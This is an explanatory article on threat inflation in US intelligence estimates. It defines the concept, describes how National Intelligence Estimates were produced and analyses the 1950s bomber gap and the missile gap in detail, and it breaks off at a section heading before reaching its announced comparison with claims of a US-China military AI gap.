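# Threat inflation from the missile gap to claims of a US-China military AI gap

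## What is threat inflation, and how is a rival's strength estimated?

Threat inflation means presenting a rival's capability or hostility as greater than the available evidence supports. The standard American example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Many officers and politicians said the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach another continent, when it had fielded only a handful. Since 2017, many Americans have said the United States is losing a military artificial intelligence (AI) race with China. Such statements are gap claims, which are public claims that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, in some class of weapon or technology.

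Military AI includes software that picks out vehicles in satellite images, forecasts when an engine will fail or suggests plans to a commander. It also includes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them.

A gap claim can be true, and a false one can be an honest mistake.

### Inflation and honest error

In *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, the political scientists Thrall and Cramer (2009) start by defining threat inflation as elites' attempts to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They concede that several contributors to the volume find this definition imperfect.

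*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004), an article on the American case for invading Iraq in 2003, lists four signs that are easier to apply. Any one of them separates inflation from ordinary caution. First, a claim may go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible. Second, a speaker may assert the worst case on a series of largely unrelated questions, which is suspicious because honest errors should overstate some threats and understate others. Third, a speaker may believe alarming reports on weak evidence but demand strong evidence for reassuring ones. Fourth, the argument may be circular. Kaufmann's example is that officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and then treated the weapons as evidence of the intentions.

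A speaker can inflate a threat without lying. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of someone who warns a skier on a gentle New Hampshire slope about avalanches, using stories from the Canadian Rockies. Every word is true, but the speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, reserves the term "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and calls sincere alarm "threat emphasis." The distinction matters for assigning blame, but Rosenberg admits that it is hard to draw without knowing what the speaker intended. It is more practical to compare a claim with the evidence that existed when the speaker made it.

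Some scholars doubt that even this is possible. Thrall and Cramer describe the position of realists, who explain what states do mainly by power and insecurity. Realists argue that leaders prepare for the worst because they cannot know another state's intentions. In their view, apparent inflation is usually a disagreement about how likely the worst is, which only hindsight can settle. This is a fair warning against treating every wrong estimate as an inflated one. The argument is weaker where records show what officials knew, because historians can then compare a speech with the advice the speaker had received.

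Before the Iraq war, officials described Saddam Hussein as a madman whom no threat could deter. This looks like inflation because, as Kaufmann notes, the intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged an unprovoked Iraqi attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction unlikely. Kaufmann also holds that the errors about the weapons themselves did not come from the intelligence agencies, which seems too generous to them. According to *Intelligence Estimates*, a 2011 review by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff, parts of the estimate were significantly inaccurate. The agencies agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs, and even some senior Iraqi military leaders believed that the weapons existed. But the analysts clearly failed to tell readers how thin and ambiguous their evidence was. The agencies overestimated the threat, apparently in good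 faith, and political leaders then exaggerated it further.

### What an estimate is about

"How strong is the rival?" is really several questions, and evidence that answers one of them may say little about the next.

| Subject of the estimate | Typical evidence | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Budgets, factories, engineers, raw materials | Whether the rival will spend them on this weapon |
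| Research | Scientific papers, patents, tests | Whether anyone can turn the result into a working product |
| Production | Images of factories, orders for parts | Whether the products work, and where they go |
| Deployed numbers | Images of bases, intercepted messages | Whether units use what they have |
| Adoption (use by military units in their work) | Manuals, training schedules, accounts from units | How well they use it |
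| Skill in use | Exercises, combat | Whether leaders mean to fight |
| Intention | Speeches, doctrine, past conduct | Whether leaders are sincere, or will change their minds |

Suppose that university researchers publish forty papers on detecting submarines in sonar recordings. Their navy invites bids for software that does this and later picks a supplier. A foreign newspaper reports that the navy "uses AI to hunt submarines," and a legislator in that foreign country warns that the navy can now find their country's submarines. The papers are evidence of research and the notice inviting bids is evidence that the navy wants the software, but neither shows that any ship carries it. Even if ships do carry it, the crews may have switched it off because it kept mistaking whales for submarines. Observers could also underestimate the navy, which may already have a better system that it has kept secret.

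The table includes resources because of the Second World War. Steury (1996), in *Intentions and Capabilities*, a CIA collection of declassified estimates, explains that the war had shown how much a fully mobilized economy counted, so postwar strategists cared less about the forces a country had on hand than about its latent resources and its ability to organize them.

A rival's intentions are a separate question from its capabilities. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's work on the subject, Garthoff describes two parallel series of American papers between 1946 and 1952. One covered whether Soviet leaders intended to start a war. The other described the attack that Soviet forces could mount, usually one and a half to two years ahead, without addressing how likely it was. The date of danger moved later with each new paper. A reader who saw only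 the second series could easily have mistaken it for a forecast.

### National Intelligence Estimates

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies on a question, with their dissents recorded. The CIA's Office of National Estimates produced the first one in 1950. As Steury describes the early system, a board of ten to fifteen senior officers, many of them former academics, combined contributions from across the government into a single text. The contributors included the CIA, the intelligence branches of the armed services and the State Department, the National Security Agency and, from 1961, the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Director of Central Intelligence, who also ran the CIA, was responsible for the judgments, and the director's view prevailed in the main text.

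An agency that could not accept a judgment explained its objection in a footnote or in the body of the estimate, usually under its chief's title. In an example Garthoff gives from February 1960, the main text of an NIE said Soviet forces were intended primarily to deter attack. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented, writing that they were as likely to be intended for outright military conquest as for any other purpose. Policymakers received both opinions, and the footnote counted as part of the estimate.

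The process for writing estimates has since changed. As the Congressional Research Service described it in 2011, the National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), circulates terms of reference, and one or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then negotiate over the draft, which can take a long time, though the 2002 Iraq estimate took four weeks. Agencies can still record dissents as "alternate views," but how freely they do so depends on the political climate. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching intelligence officers that they can protect their jobs only by staying silent. If Curlee is right, unanimity in a recent estimate is weaker evidence of real agreement than it would have been in 1960.

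An NIE covers only the foreign side, which is its main limitation for gap claims. It is not a net assessment, which directly compares the two countries' forces and plans. The Congressional Research Service recounts that before the 1991 Gulf War, intelligence assessments (though not an NIE) led senators to expect at least six months of fighting and many American casualties. Several voted against the war partly for that reason, but the ground campaign ended in days. A former committee staff member complained that nobody had given the senators a comparison of American and Iraqi forces or told them that stealth aircraft would take part.

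Most estimates are secret, at least for some years, but the agencies also publish an unclassified annual survey. The March 2026 edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), lists AI first among its technological challenges.

### Possible and probable estimates

A possible estimate projects the most a rival could build with its known resources, while a probable estimate projects what the rival is likely to build. Military planners have good reason to want the first, since they must prepare for what an enemy could do. Smith recalls in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* that the young CIA had no comparable doctrine of its own and adopted much of the military's way of thinking.

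Analysts can inflate a threat by comparing what a rival could build with what their own country plans to build. If a rival's factory could make ten missiles a month, the possible estimate over two years is 240. An analyst who knows that the missile keeps failing its tests and that the rival is short of money might put the probable figure at 60. If the analyst's own country plans to build 100, the possible figure gives a deficit of 140 and the probable figure gives a lead of 40, from the same evidence. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* attributes most of the missile gap misperception to this kind of mismatch, in which people compared what the Soviet Union could deploy with what the United States planned to deploy.

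Giving both kinds of estimate does not fully solve the problem. A 1999 National Intelligence Estimate on foreign missiles included both "most likely" and "could" projections, but the drafters put the "could" projections first, where readers were most likely to see them.

### Upward and downward bias

Secrecy pushes estimates up in two ways. A closed rival leaves analysts with little evidence, and Steury observes that policymakers demand the most comprehensive analysis where usable evidence is scarcest. Secrecy at home keeps outsiders from checking their estimates. The Cato Institute points out that few people have their own surveillance satellites, so most of what the public learns about foreign weapons comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it.

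Planners assume the worst case when they lack evidence. Garthoff writes that American estimators hedged toward the most threatening plausible case because they believed an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only mean too much insurance.

Overstating a threat can also bring an agency more money. An air force that reports many enemy bombers strengthens its own case for fighters, and Steury notes that one piece of intelligence could greatly affect an agency's resources, however much or little it mattered to the country. Private firms can face the same temptation. The Arms Control Association notes that the government often hires companies to assess foreign missile defenses when those companies could later win contracts to defeat those defenses. Taxpayers have little reason to object, because each loses only a small amount.

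Politicians usually suffer more politically for appearing to underestimate a threat than for overstating it, but there are exceptions. Rosenberg recalls that Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney in 2012 for calling Russia the biggest geopolitical threat to the United States, and that Romney suffered for it. Rivals also boast about their strength. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev greatly exaggerated his missile force because he wanted Americans to believe his claims.

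These incentives are reasons to check an estimate, but they do not show that it is wrong. An air force with a budget to defend can still be right about the bombers. The same caution applies to those who allege inflation. The Cato Institute and the Quincy Institute, another think tank that writes often on the subject, both favor a more restrained American foreign policy, which is easier to argue for when threats seem smaller.

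Other habits, such as contempt, push estimates down. An observer who considers a rival backward can attribute its failures to incompetence and its successes to theft or luck, in which case no result will change that view.

Another source of error is mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as we do. American analysts cared most about weapons that could cross oceans and expected Soviet planners to share that priority. Garthoff reports that in February 1960 they estimated the Soviet requirement for medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers at 250. The Soviet Union later deployed 709, because the American and allied nuclear forces near its borders worried it far more than Washington had supposed. Mirror-imaging can also produce overestimates. It led the same analysts to expect a large fleet of refueling aircraft, most of which the Soviet Union never built.

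Successful concealment is the third source of underestimates. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) looks back on the estimate of September 19, 1962, in which the board Kent led missed the Soviet deployment of offensive missiles in Cuba. Concealment can also lead to overestimates years later. After the 1991 Gulf War, outsiders learned how much Iraq had hidden, and in the 2002 estimate analysts cited that history when they judged that Iraq was still hiding large parts of its weapons programs. Analysts who reason this way no longer treat a lack of evidence as a reason to doubt the threat.

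### The security dilemma

Even accurate estimates can feed an arms race. No authority stands above states to protect them, and no state can be sure what another intends. So a state buys arms for its own safety, its neighbor sees a growing danger and buys arms in turn, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. The Quincy Institute's *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* describes this cycle, called the security dilemma, as largely unavoidable between major powers, though exaggerated perceptions make it worse. Psychology contributes because people tend to explain their own arming by circumstances and a rival's by its character, as Thrall and Cramer note. In Rosenberg's account, threatening speeches can have a similar effect to weapons because they shape how the other side interprets each military move. According to Garthoff, American estimators of the early Cold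 War rarely considered that Soviet programs might be partly a response to American ones. He adds that Soviet intelligence seems to have considerably exaggerated Western belligerence and capabilities in the same years.

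## How did the United States come to believe in a bomber gap?

The bomber gap was the false belief that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons between the two countries. The belief was strongest in 1955 and 1956, but Americans had begun overestimating Soviet airpower and calling for more bombers years earlier. Verrier, in a *RUSI Journal* study of early Soviet jet fighters, traces the overestimates back to the early 1940s. According to *The Bomber Gap* (2012), a post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk, a presidential commission called in January 1948 for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable.

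### The Bison and the flypast

In February 1954 the trade magazine *Aviation Week* published pictures of a new Soviet jet bomber, the M-4, which Western officials called the Bison. Foreigners saw it at the May Day parade that spring. The plane seemed to rival the B-52, the jet bomber the US Air Force was preparing to bring into service. American analysts had expected Soviet progress to be gradual. In a 1954 National Intelligence Estimate, they projected about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a short history printed with the declassified estimates.

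At the Aviation Day display near Moscow in July 1955, ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand, turned around out of sight and flew past again. They were probably all the Bisons in existence. Accounts differ on how many aircraft spectators thought they saw. The CIA's history gives at least 20. In a popular version, eight more aircraft joined the second pass, for a total of 28. Arms Control Wonk describes ten Bisons and Bears (slower, propeller-driven Soviet heavy bombers) passing six times, for a total of 60. The figure of 20 best fits the estimates that followed.

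American intelligence did not think a hoax explained its bomber count, although later writers usually describe the flypast as a deliberate trick. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a special estimate agreed on by the intelligence agencies, analysts judged it unlikely that Soviet deception had inflated their count for mid-1956, because Soviet officials had passed up easy ways to raise it. By then there was also better evidence than an air show, since competent observers had seen 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together on April 26, 1956.

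### From one display to 800 bombers

The projected fleet was far larger than anything observers had seen. A simple reconstruction shows how analysts could get from one to the other:

1. Observers see 20 Bisons flying. Some aircraft are always under repair, so up to 40 may exist.
2. One factory builds about five a month. This was roughly the CIA's estimate for the Moscow plant in the second quarter of 1956. In four years it adds 240, making 280.
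3. A second factory works at the same rate and adds another 240, making 520.

In January 1957, US intelligence agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 Bison and 300 Bear bombers by mid-1960. They may have assumed that one factory would speed up production instead of two working steadily, but either assumption gives the same result.

The double counting at the flypast makes little difference to this calculation. If observers had counted ten aircraft instead of 20, the total would have fallen from 520 to 500. The production rate matters much more. The CIA's *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) includes late evidence that the Soviet Union had built fewer than ten Bisons in the first half of that year. One factory working at that pace would have brought the fleet to about 120 by mid-1960. The flypast misled analysts by persuading them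 that mass production had begun. They then estimated the rate partly from the experience of American aircraft factories since the Second World War.

They also relied on an argument about what Soviet leaders must want. In a March 1956 NIE, the agencies reasoned that the Soviet Union needed to be able to strike the United States, would have to rely mainly on aircraft until its missiles were ready, and would therefore build many bombers. They described the resulting force as one the Soviet Union "could acquire, and which we believe it is likely to acquire," treating a single estimate as both possible and probable. They did warn that Soviet leaders might decide to concentrate on missiles instead. The 1957 paper on deception went further, admitting that the forecast rested more on deduction than on tangible evidence and that self-deception could not be ruled out.

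The forecasts then fell every year. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compares the 1957 and 1958 estimates. John Eisenhower wrote it for the White House, where he worked on the staff of his father, President Dwight Eisenhower. The table adds the earlier figures. All the figures cover Bisons and Bears together, and the 1957 and 1958 columns include tanker versions, which refuel other aircraft.

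| Forecast for | Estimates of August 1956 and January 1957 | 1957 estimate | 1958 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 220 | 90–150 | – |
| 1958 | – | 150–250 | 100–125 |
| 1959 | – | 250–450 | 100–150 |
| 1960 | 800 | 400–600 | 100–200 |
| 1961 | – | 400–600 | 150–250 |
| 1962 | – | 400–600 | 200–300 |

The Soviet Union built about 93 Bisons before production ended in 1963, and kept about 100 Bears in service as bombers. The forecast of 500 Bisons was therefore more than five times too high. Some writers overstate the error by comparing the 93 Bisons with the full forecast of 800 bombers, which included Bears. The forecast for Bears was about three times too high, and the flypast cannot explain that, since Soviet officials showed only three Bears in July 1955. The 1954 projection of about 100 jet bombers was the most accurate, though it was made before anyone had much evidence.

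The fleet was small partly because the Bison could not fly to most American targets and back without refueling. The CIA's *Soviet Aircraft Production* (1959), a briefing for the National Security Council, reported that operational units had only about 12 modified Bisons that could make the round trip with a single refueling. By the late 1950s Soviet leaders had decided to concentrate on intercontinental missiles.

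The agencies made the opposite mistake about medium bombers, which could reach Europe and Asia but could reach the United States only on a one-way trip. The CIA's *Validity Study and Post Mortem on NIE 11-4-57* (1958) found that the 1956 estimate had somewhat underestimated how many medium bombers the Soviet Union would add. The cause was probably the same mirror-imaging that misled analysts about shorter-range missiles.

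### The claim reaches Congress

In February 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told senators that Soviet Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s and that he expected the Soviet Union to keep that lead for some time. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force with presidential ambitions, then held three months of hearings on airpower. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be stronger from 1958 on and "may feel that he should attack." The Aircraft Industries Association, which represented manufacturers, also raised the alarm on the front page of *Soviets Gain on U.S. Airpower Lead* (1956), though the headline still described the United States as ahead.

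Twining's count was wrong. By June 1956 the CIA believed the Soviet Union had built at most 27 Bisons through the end of 1955, whereas Boeing had built about 30 B-52s by the middle of that year. But the CIA had only just lowered its own figure, so Twining may have been repeating a number that intelligence officers then believed. The worry about production also had some basis. The CIA estimated that Soviet factories had built 38 Bears in the first half of 1956, when American forces accepted only 16 heavy bombers of any kind.

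The decision to compare only heavy bombers is harder to excuse, because it left out most of the American force. American forces had accepted 1,944 medium bombers from 1953 through 1955, while the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had about 470 jet medium bombers. American medium bombers could also use bases near the Soviet Union, which had no bases near the United States. Leaving out medium bombers fits the definition of threat inflation better than miscounting the Bisons does.

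### What the U-2 photographs changed

President Eisenhower doubted the gap but had no evidence against it. In June 1956 he approved ten days of flights over the Soviet Union by the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew higher than Soviet fighters could reach. Pilots made five flights between July 4 and July 10, when Eisenhower stopped them after a Soviet protest. The Air Force had claimed the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bison bombers. The U-2 photographs showed none at the nine long-range bomber bases they covered.

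In a rival account, U-2 photographs made the error worse. The pilot Martin Knutson, in an interview published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, recalled flying over an airfield at Engels in 1957 and finding it full of Bisons. He believed he had proved the gap until analysts concluded that he had photographed the whole fleet in one place. Other writers date the picture to July 9, 1956, place the airfield in the Leningrad area and count 30 aircraft. They say analysts raised the estimate by multiplying the 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases. Temple (2019), in *?Soviet Airfield?*, a letter on a hobbyist's website, says a different pilot took the picture at Engels on July 5. That is unlikely, because the July 5 flight went only a little over 200 kilometers past Moscow, and Engels is several hundred kilometers farther.

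Where and when Knutson took the photograph remains unsettled, but it did not raise the estimate. In January 1957, the forecast for 1960 was 800 heavy bombers. The NIE that November, which the photograph is supposed to have inflated, lowered that to 400–600. The declassified parts of the CIA's post mortem on that NIE do not mention any such picture. They record that the previous year's forecast had been too high and that heavy bombers were the main dispute in the new one.

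The first U-2 flights disproved only part of the bomber gap claim within weeks. The CIA had already cut its count of Bisons by June 25, before any U-2 crossed the Soviet border, partly because observers saw so few of them at the Moscow factory. The July photographs then disproved the Air Force's figure for the current fleet. They could not show how many bombers Soviet factories would build by 1960, and the forecast of that number survived for more than a year.

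Secrecy slowed the correction. Many CIA analysts had no clearance to see the photographs, and the agency kept the information out of its publications. When it began giving out lower production figures in November 1956, it could not reveal the main reason for the change. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the earlier figures to get more money, or that the White House had lowered the new ones to reduce spending.

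The estimators were also reluctant to reopen an argument. The CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), written that May, put the force at 35–45 Bisons and 30–40 Bears, compared with the 90 and 130 the estimators had projected for the middle of the year. They thought the agencies could agree on a correction at once, but they advised against publishing one. They needed several more months of evidence to settle the larger question of the future force, and they did not want to revise one part of the military forecast by itself.

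The military services read the same evidence differently. The Army had rejected the forecast of 800. In the November 1957 estimate, the Army and the Joint Staff thought the new figures were still too high, while the Navy accepted only the low end, 400 aircraft for 1960 to 1962. The Air Force held that the published range covered only bombers and that tankers would be additional. Each service's position suited its budget, but the lower figures were closer to the truth.

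In April 1958 Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimators, reported that Bison production seemed to be winding down. The Air Force responded in May with a list of places that no U-2 had photographed. It suggested that factories at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk were building heavy bombers and delivering them to bases at Engels, Bila Tserkva and Orsha. It was reasonable to ask for more photographs, since the flights had covered only a small part of the country and Kuybyshev did build Bears. But the gaps in coverage were a poor reason to keep the higher figures, because some places would always remain unphotographed. The agencies had already considered a hidden fleet in 1957 and thought it unlikely, because a fair amount of evidence from independent sources gave no sign of one. In December 1959 a British pilot flew a U-2 over Engels and Kuybyshev and brought back no evidence of a large hidden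 force.

### What the fear bought

The first acceleration of B-52 production came before the flypast that supposedly caused it. Around June 1955, after weeks of conflicting reports on Soviet airpower, TIME reported that Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott had sped up production by 35 percent, so that the Air Force would have 500 B-52s by 1958 instead of 1959.

In 1956, shortly before the Air Force's testimony, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20. Congress also voted the Air Force more money than Eisenhower had requested. But Boeing was far short of the new goal, and American forces accepted only ten heavy bombers in the second quarter of that year. Once it had the U-2 photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52s. TIME's *defense airplane slowdown* reported that Wilson cut the goal to 15 a month in 1957, saying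 that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. He also cut it because an improved B-52 was on the way, and slower production would leave the Air Force with fewer of the old model.

The bomber gap explains fewer American bombers than popular accounts suggest. They attribute to it both the almost 750 B-52s that the United States eventually built and the more than 2,000 B-47s, its main medium jet bomber. Most of the B-47s had been delivered by the end of 1955, too early for the gap to have been the cause. Before the flypast, the Air Force already planned to have 500 B-52s, although early reports of the Bison may have influenced that plan. The gap can therefore explain at most about 250 B-52s, along with the rush to get the first 500 a year sooner. Even 250 is probably too many, because the Air Force was still buying B-52s after the estimates had collapsed. *Penetrating the Iron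 Curtain* describes how American fears had by then moved on to Soviet missiles.

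## Why were Soviet missile numbers overestimated?

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. The missile had flown from Tyuratam, a new test range in Kazakhstan, toward the Kamchatka Peninsula on the Pacific coast. On October 4 a rocket from the same range put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and a much heavier satellite followed a month later. The United States had no ICBM in service until September 1959.

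Before these launches, American intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961, according to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020), a history of early American spying on Soviet missiles. In December 1957 the agencies moved their estimate up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Arms Control Association dates the first Soviet ICBM on combat duty to January 1960, so the older forecast was more accurate.

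### Missiles, launchers and forecasts

The agencies made their largest overestimate in the same month. The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate on which they all worked, projected that Soviet forces would start with up to 10 ICBMs and could have 100 about a year later. Two or at most three years after the first ten, they could have 500. A later CIA review took this to mean 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961.

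The agencies had picked the figure of 500 missiles arbitrarily, to test whether the Soviet economy could support a large missile program, and they wrote that they had no evidence that the Soviet Union actually planned this one. They calculated that factories would have to reach a rate of about 40 missiles a month and that the force would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion. But they also concluded that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and they made a force that was only possible look probable by defining "substantial" as 500 missiles.

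At that point the agencies knew of only four launches from Tyuratam, and two of those had carried satellites. The Joint Staff's intelligence chief did not think the real ICBM test program had begun.

The figure of 500 also counted missiles rather than launchers. The agencies imagined 50 sites with five launchers each, so half of the missiles would be ready to fire and half would be reloads. The number of launchers limits the size of a first attack, so the agencies made it their main measure from February 1960. In that month's estimate, printed in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they projected 140 to 200 launchers with missiles in mid-1961, and all agreed that more than 200 was unlikely.

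By August 1960 the CIA and the military services could no longer agree on a range. For mid-1961, the Air Force expected 200 Soviet missiles, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The actual numbers in the table come from *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter.

| Date of estimate | Author | Launchers in mid-1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
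|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All agencies | 250, with 500 missiles (mid-1960 to mid-1961) | – |
| February 1960 | Main text | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Main text | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
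| June 1961 | State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Main text | 10–25 (in September) | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | | **4** | **91** |

The 1957 and 1960 estimates forecast the size of the Soviet missile force in mid-1961, while the 1961 estimates assessed its current size. Most writers put the actual force at four launchers. The Arms Control Association counts only two ICBMs at the end of 1960, but the difference is small compared with a forecast of 150.

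Inside the government, the missile gap was mainly a forecast. In August 1960 most of the agencies thought the Soviet Union had about ten ICBMs in the field, but the CIA expected 150 within a year. Some accounts credit the CIA with the right answer because they confuse its estimate of existing missiles with its forecast. For example, Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that CIA analysts argued for no more than a dozen Soviet ICBMs while the Air Force claimed there could be hundreds.

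### Good evidence on tests, little on production

American intelligence agencies could track Soviet test flights with radar and intercepted radio signals. In February 1961 Sherman Kent wrote a note for the CIA director to use in briefing Congress. It remained an unpublished draft, which survives in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). Kent was confident that the agencies had detected virtually every successful launch. But he called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and wrote that the estimators would have preferred to give no numbers at all. They gave numbers because the Soviet ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer, and because military planners needed figures.

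The agencies' calculations from June 1961 show how they filled the gap. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), they admitted that they had not found the factory, though they suspected a few large ones, probably in the city of Kuybyshev. So they worked out what one factory could do:

1. It starts in early 1959 and takes 18 months to reach 10 to 15 missiles a month. If output rises evenly, it builds roughly 90 to 135 missiles on the way.
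2. It works at full speed until mid-1961 and builds another 120 to 180. The agencies rounded the total to between 200 and 300.
3. Tests, space launches and other uses take some of the missiles, leaving 125 to 200 for military units.

This is a sensible account of what a factory could build, but nobody had measured actual production. The agencies did warn that the real number could be higher or lower. The range in the February 1960 estimate was also based on factory capacity. Parkinson and Potter explain that its low end matched the output of one factory and its high end the output of two.

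### The search for launch sites

In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 places where the Soviet Union might have been deploying ICBMs. It could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Of the others, it classed none as probable, four as possible and 12 as undetermined, and it considered the rest doubtful or ruled them out.

The estimators decided that a lack of firm evidence of missile deployment did not prove that no missiles had been deployed. They had some reason for this, since they had often needed a year or two to learn the size of Soviet airfield and air-defense missile programs. They had also photographed only part of the country, and Soviet officials moved missile equipment at night and gave missile crews disguised postal addresses.

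But a search that finds nothing is still evidence, especially against a large force. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, concluded from American experience that a force of 500 missiles could take as many as 500,000 construction workers, along with numerous factories. The analysts could have missed a particular launch site because it was in unphotographed territory, but that could not explain why they had seen so few signs of such an enormous effort.

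The search also became harder during 1960. Earlier Soviet ICBMs could cover most of the United States only from the northwestern Soviet Union or the Soviet Far East. In January and July, the Soviet Union tested missiles with lighter nosecones to about 7,000 nautical miles, far enough to reach any American target from almost anywhere on Soviet territory. The best area for launch sites now stretched from Moscow to Lake Baikal, and within it analysts could rule out only the major cities and places without a railway. On May 1, Soviet forces shot down the U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, which ended American flights over the Soviet Union. Powers was on his way to photograph Plesetsk, where the Soviet Union was deploying its first ICBMs, and Yur'ya, where it was building launchers for a newer missile.

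In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird argue that the agencies did not recognize at the time that they had to prove a negative, which required full coverage of every potential launch site. According to Day, the Air Force insisted that large numbers of missiles could be in territory nobody had yet examined, as it had with bombers.

Analysts could rule out a large missile gap without full photographic coverage, although they needed full coverage to rule out every missile. Suppose that the Soviet Union had 200 launchers in 25 groups of eight, the typical size that analysts later inferred from photographs. If photographs covered half of the suitable land and the groups were scattered at random, the chance that all 25 lay in the other half would be about one in 33 million, compared with one in two for a single group. Soviet planners could have improved these odds by choosing places that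 were hard to photograph, but this would have been difficult for 25 large sites that all needed railways. The Air Force's argument was therefore much stronger for a few hidden missiles than for the hundreds it was forecasting.

### A build-up that did not happen

The estimators expected the Soviet force to grow steadily. Cabell (1961), then acting director of the CIA, told President Kennedy's staff in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor* that the agency had believed the Soviet Union was several years into a "relatively steady though deliberately paced program" of deployment. The force actually had four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, and 38 in mid-1962.

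The estimates were too high mainly because the first Soviet ICBM, which American analysts called the SS-6, was hard to deploy in large numbers. It weighed about 500,000 pounds and could travel long distances only by rail. Each missile needed at least five large rail tank cars of liquid propellant, which could not stay in the missile for long. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders decided to field only a few SS-6s and concentrate on developing a smaller missile.

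The test flights gave little hint of this. From mid-1957 to mid-1960, about 80 percent of the ICBMs that left the ground flew successfully, and the Soviet Union kept testing them. Analysts saw a reliable missile and assumed that the Soviet Union would want many. The SS-6 flew well enough to remain the main Soviet space rocket, but the tests did not show that keeping dozens of them ready for war was practical.

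The estimators also based their forecasts on what they thought Soviet leaders needed, much as they had with bombers. They calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple American bomber bases and missile sites. Because the United States planned to have many more missiles in protected sites after 1961, they concluded that 1961 would be the Soviet Union's best chance to gain an advantage. Although they did not expect Soviet leaders to fund a crash program, with top priority and extra money to field weapons as fast as possible, they expected them to build enough missiles to threaten the American bases. This was still far more than the Soviet Union built.

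### From possible to probable estimates

Politicians and journalists compared the estimates with American forces, which the agencies had not done. Howard Stoertz, who reviewed the episode for the CIA in 1968, thought that the estimates had contributed to the missile gap crisis but had not caused it. He blamed the shock of the Soviet launches and public comparisons between estimated Soviet capabilities and planned American programs.

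In January 1960 Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the government was changing how it estimated Soviet missile numbers. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability," whereas the new estimate covered what the Soviet Union would probably do. The new method was better, but it looked suspicious because it lowered the estimated threat just as Democrats were attacking the administration for neglecting that threat. Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing that month by demanding to know why the method had changed.

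Allen Dulles, the CIA director, correctly replied that the agencies also had new evidence. In November 1958 a panel of outside missile experts expected 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. By late August 1959 there had been only 15. This slower pace persuaded the panel, and then the agencies, that the Soviet Union was not running a crash program.

The Arms Control Association's explanation, that people compared possible Soviet missiles with planned American ones, accounts for only part of the error. The forecast for mid-1961 fell from about 250 Soviet launchers in December 1957 to between 140 and 200 in February 1960. Even if the switch from possible to probable numbers caused the whole drop, it removed less than half of the overestimate. The "probable" forecast was still at least 35 times too high, and its main text had changed little by the presidential election of November 1960.

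### Service interests and Khrushchev's boasts

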